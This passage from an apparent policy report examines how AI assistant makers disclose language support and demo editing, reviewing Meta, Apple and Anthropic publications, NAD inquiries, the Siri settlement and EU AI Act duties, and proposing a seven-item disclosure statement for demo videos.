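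The International Network also advises starting with small runs, but says that what evaluators with little money should test first is an open question. Some evidence suggests testing ordinary rephrasings before simulated breakdowns. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and, separately, made tools and services fail with a probability of 20%. Most models handled the failures well, but many did worse when only the wording changed. Those agents worked with text, so a voice assistant might be more fragile when its connection fails. Still, a team can have five people ask for the same timer in their own words at almost no cost, before it records any tasks in noisy conditions.

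## What should companies disclose about where a product works, and who can require it?

Companies usually publish the languages and countries that a product supports, but rarely how often it succeeds in each. Neither US advertising law nor the EU's AI Act requires the makers of ordinary consumer assistants to publish success rates. US law can penalise a company afterwards for a misleading demo. The AI Act will require accuracy figures only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, and not before December 2027. A short statement with each demo would give customers much of the information they now lack.

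### What users in Lyon and Nairobi can find out

Meta's *How to use live translation on AI glasses* is a typical language list, with 20 languages that work with an internet connection, six that also work offline, and four that work on the Meta Ray-Ban Display. Swahili is in none of these groups, so someone in Nairobi can rule out the glasses for Swahili conversations before buying them. French is in all three, but a buyer in Lyon can't learn from the list how accurate the translation is or whether Meta sells each model in France.

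A list of individual languages also gives little information about how well a product translates between them. Twenty languages make 190 pairs, and a translator that works well between English and Spanish may work poorly between Thai and Greek.

To find out where Siri AI works, a customer has to combine Apple's lists of languages, regions and devices. The Lyon user can speak French to it on a Mac but not on an iPhone, and the same is true for a Spanish speaker in Madrid using Spanish. The Nairobi user can't speak Swahili to it, but Apple's announced regional exclusions don't stop them from using English. The lists don't show how well Siri AI understands French or Kenyan English.

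Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the opposite strengths, because it reports quality but not where a product is on sale.

| Published information | French speaker in Lyon | Swahili speaker in Nairobi | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's translation page | Supported, including offline and on the Display model | Not supported | None |
| Apple's lists for Siri AI | Supported on a Mac, not on an iPhone | Only in another language, such as English | None |
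| Anthropic's system card | High-resource languages averaged 91.0% | 87.0%, against 92.9% in English | Score on a written exam |

The Swahili score doesn't cover speech, or the mixture of Swahili and English that many people in Nairobi use.

Notes attached to demo videos could fill some of these gaps, but they tend to be brief and easy to miss. Google's edited Gemini video of December 2023 opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* reports that Google disclosed the reduced delay and shortened answers in the description, below the "more" button, and linked to a post about how it made the video. The opening note was true, but it didn't mention that the prompts were typed. According to Assembly Magazine, which drew on a Bloomberg report, researchers had also picked the best interactions and added a synthetic voice.

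### What companies promised in New Delhi

At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI as signatories, but not Apple.

One of the two commitments is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages and cultures. The other commitment concerns how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity.

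Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the companies made two voluntary commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised usage statistics, but agreed only to strengthen their testing in other languages. If that account is complete, a company could keep its testing commitment by helping to build a Yoruba benchmark without publishing its own product's score.

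Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the commitment but warned that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and testers to be independent of the companies. Some companies already give outside researchers access to their models, but this lets a company choose who evaluates it.

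It is hard to attribute any particular publication to the commitment so far. Anthropic was already publishing scores by language before the summit. In July the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, issued *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which gives guidance on testing in many languages whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The guidance cites the commitments, but the Forum doesn't present it as fulfilling them, and it contains no scores for any company's model.

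The guidance is still useful as a standard for disclosure. The Forum recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of combining them into one score. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure outside English could come from the model or the filters around it. If the signatories applied this advice to ordinary tasks as well as dangerous ones, the Nairobi user would have much better information.

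### When a demonstration becomes a false advertisement

The main US precedent on faked demonstrations concerns television commercials from 1959 for Rapid Shave, a Colgate-Palmolive shaving cream. The commercials appeared to show the cream softening sandpaper so well that a razor could shave it clean immediately. The "sandpaper" was actually plexiglass with loose sand on it. Real sandpaper of that kind could be shaved, but only after soaking for about 80 minutes.

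In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the US Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the undisclosed mock-up was deceptive in itself. Even if the shaving cream could do what the company claimed, the commercials falsely told viewers that they were seeing the proof for themselves. Under the ruling, advertisers can still use props, such as mashed potato in place of ice cream that would melt under the lights, provided that the commercial doesn't use the potato to prove how good the ice cream looks.

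By the same reasoning, a company demonstrating a kitchen assistant could use plastic vegetables, but it would take a legal risk if it presented typed prompts as live speech. The company could not defend itself by showing that the assistant can also understand speech. The case is much less useful against companies that show only successful takes. If an assistant fails 19 times and the company shows the twentieth take, the viewer sees a real product doing a real task, and there is no mock-up to disclose. A regulator would have to argue instead that the clip misleads people about how the product usually performs.

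#### The industry's own watchdog

Many US advertising disputes go to the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body that can recommend changes to an advertisement but can't fine anyone. If a company refuses to cooperate, NAD can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission. NAD asked whether the Gemini video accurately showed how the model responded to voice and video, and how quickly. According to BBB National Programs (2024), NAD's parent organisation, Google then voluntarily unlisted the video. Unlisting removed the video from search results, but the inquiry ended without a ruling on what an AI demo must disclose.

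BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) describes a case in which NAD went further. Apple had put "Available Now" above a list of Apple Intelligence features that it released in stages between October 2024 and March 2025, after the iPhone 16 had gone on sale. NAD found that the claim was unsupported when Apple first made it, and that the footnotes were not clear enough and were too far from the claim. Apple disagreed but said it would follow the recommendations.

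CTV News' *Apple agrees to US$250M settlement over AI Siri claims* reports that NAD also found Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now". NAD's own announcement is more limited. NAD did not review the video of the more personal Siri or Apple's other claims about those features, because Apple had permanently withdrawn the video and changed the claims during the inquiry. NAD treated these claims as if it had recommended that Apple stop making them.

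NAD has since looked at claims about performance as well as release dates. In June 2026, *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) reported four AI-related inquiries in 12 months, the latest into a fall-detection system. A case about a rival system, made by SafelyYou, closed in August. SafelyYou had advertised "over 99% accuracy", according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*.

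A figure like that is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted. If 1% of video clips contain a fall, a detector that never reports one still classifies 99% of the clips correctly. A claim that an assistant is "95% accurate in Hindi" needs the same scrutiny.

#### The Siri lawsuits

Apple's Siri advertising led to a much more expensive dispute. Apple promoted personalised Siri features in presentations, on its website and in a television commercial, then delayed them in March 2025 (MacRumors, *Siri Settlement Approved*, 2026). Buyers sued, claiming that Apple had advertised abilities that did not exist, and in May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle.

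The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers U.S. residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16 model in the country between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Each claim is worth $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people apply. AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026) gives a claim deadline of 21 December 2026. The final approval hearing is set for 24 February 2027, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026), and payments will start some months later.

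The law firm commentary *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (Loeb & Loeb, 2026) puts the number of devices covered at roughly 37 million. The $250 million settlement therefore costs Apple about $6.76 per device, less than 1% of the iPhone 16's $799 launch price. Before lawyers' fees, it is enough to pay $25 per device on 10 million devices, or 27% of the total. The sum may still deter smaller companies, but it is modest for a feature that Apple used to promote a whole generation of phones.

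The settlement sets no rule for later demos, because Apple admitted no wrongdoing and the court didn't decide whether Apple broke the law. It also excludes buyers in Lyon and Nairobi, whatever they saw in Apple's presentations.

Shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service have brought a separate case. CNA's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* reports that in February 2026 Apple asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing there was no proof the company knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected. Records of how often the features worked before the presentation would be useful evidence for either side on that point.

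All these cases depend on a company claiming or implying something false. A company that says only "now available in Swahili" has made a true statement even if the assistant fails half the time, so a regulator would have to show that customers would take the words as a promise of quality.

European consumer law has a similar limit, though it covers more kinds of information. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about a product's availability, expected results, and testing, and it bans omitting information that an average buyer needs. A French regulator could argue that a demo aimed at customers in France should mention that the feature won't work on their phones. It would be harder to argue that the company must disclose the feature's success rate in French.

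### What the EU will require of high-risk systems

The AI Act comes closer to requiring tests for changes of language and context. Under Article 10, the data used to develop a high-risk system must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. The article doesn't mention language, but language is clearly part of the setting for many products. A company selling software that scores recorded job interviews in Lyon could hardly comply if it had trained and tested the software only on American English.

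Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, including those from its surroundings. The maker must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

Even for the interview software, the act sets no minimum score and doesn't always require separate results for each language, although the maker must report performance for particular groups of people where appropriate. The instructions go to the employer that uses the software, and the job applicant may never see them.

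An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, which include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product or is itself such a product, as some medical devices are.

Siri AI, Gemini for Home, Meta's Live AI and the translation on its glasses fall outside Articles 10 and 15 when people use them for everyday tasks. So do general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The classification depends on the purpose for which the maker offers the system, so the same language model could power both an exempt kitchen assistant and a high-risk recruitment tool. An assistant designed to infer emotions from a speaker's voice would probably be high-risk too, because emotion recognition is on the act's high-risk list.

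Other parts of the act do apply to consumer assistants. For example, companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and developers of general-purpose models must document those models. Neither rule requires companies to publish a product's success rate in each language.

### A statement to go with the demo

A company could close most of this gap by voluntarily disclosing seven facts. The table lists them for the invented recipe assistant from the test design, as if its maker had filmed it for a launch event.

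| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Live or edited | Edited, with 20 seconds of waiting removed |
| Number of takes | Third take; the assistant failed in the first two |
| What the product received | Live speech, with no typed prompts |
| Language and speaker | American English, rehearsed employee |
| Room and network | Quiet studio kitchen, reserved connection |
| Countries and languages at release | United States and India; English and Hindi |
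| Success rate over repeated runs | 92% for American English in a quiet kitchen; 66% in the worst combination tested, Hindi in a noisy kitchen |

Companies should report the number of tasks and runs behind their success rates, and what the tasks covered. Bhatia and colleagues point out that a health benchmark translated from English may neglect tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in many Western countries. A good score on such a benchmark could mislead a Hindi speaker with a persistent cough.

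Viewers could better judge a product's reliability if the company disclosed how many takes a demo video needed. An assistant that works 60% of the time would fail four takes in a row about 2.6% of the time, so a clip labelled "fifth take" would suggest that the product works less often than that. The company should leave out takes that failed for other reasons, such as a presenter forgetting a line.

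NAD's criticism of Apple's footnotes suggests that companies should put the most important part of the statement on screen while the clip plays. A label such as "Edited, third take, US English" fits there, and the rest can go on a linked page. If the clip shows an idea for a product that doesn't work yet, companies should say so on screen. Advertising Week's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* advises companies to disclose any enhancement clearly or, better, to leave it out.

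#### Cost

Six of the seven facts take almost no work to disclose, because the people who made the demo already know them. The exception is the success rate, which has to be measured. A small team that can manage only the 120-run check won't have a useful percentage for each combination, but it could publish the plain counts or write "not yet measured". "Not yet measured" would be reasonable for a prototype but worrying for a product already on sale.

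Even large companies can't test every language thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers for its safety tests, with full testing for some languages, basic testing for others and a minimum standard for the rest. A maker of consumer products could do the same and state each language's tier, instead of listing both French and a language nobody has tested properly as "supported".

#### Secrecy

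Companies may object to publishing their scores because rivals would probably quote the worst ones in advertisements. The first company to publish would suffer most, which is a good argument for several companies starting together. A success rate reveals little about how a product works, and companies don't have to publish the test questions. Even for tests about weapons, the Forum recommends publishing methods and overall results while keeping sensitive questions private.

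Some safety results should be an exception. A public table of how often an assistant refuses dangerous requests in each language would show an attacker which language to try. A company could give that table to regulators first and publish it after fixing the assistant's refusals in the languages where they are weak.

Lawyers may also object that a record of failed takes could be used against the company in court, which could tempt a company to stop counting them. However, a company that had disclosed a 66% success rate would be much harder to accuse of hiding it.

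Companies can also manipulate self-reported figures. A company can choose easy tasks, so 92% on its test may be worse than 80% on a competitor's. Independent testers who gave every product the same tasks would largely solve this, but they would need funding and access to the products.

#### Fewer live demos

Disclosure rules should require less of live demonstrations than of recordings, because a burden that fell mainly on live demos would give companies another reason to replace them with edited films. A live audience can already see delays and failures, so the presenter would need to mention only hidden help, such as a reserved network or a stored clip. For recordings, companies would also have to disclose the number of takes and any cuts. Edited films would then lose some of their advantage, because viewers would know how many attempts a flawless run took.

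Some companies might respond by showing nothing until release. Customers would lose an early look at the product, but they would be less likely to buy a phone for a feature that arrives two years later.

Trade fair organisers could require the statement from companies that appear on stage, and large customers could ask for it before they sign a contract. Journalists could ask for the number of takes at any launch. Advertising law could then be enforced against specific false claims about a product, such as a company describing its ninth take as its first.
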